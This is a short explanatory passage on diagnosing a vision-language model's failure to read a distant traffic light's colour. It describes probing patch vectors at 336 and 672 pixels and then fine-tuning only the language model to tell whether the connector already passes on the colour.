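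An analyst should test image resolution before testing the connector. For a distant traffic light, the analyst can train the same probe on the patch vectors at two image sizes. If the probe fails at 336 pixels but succeeds at 672, the smaller image didn't give the connector a readable colour, and a new connector would be unlikely to help. If it succeeds at both sizes, the analyst can then fine-tune only the language model on a few thousand pictures of traffic lights. If the answers become accurate on new pairs of images, the original connector was already passing on the colour.
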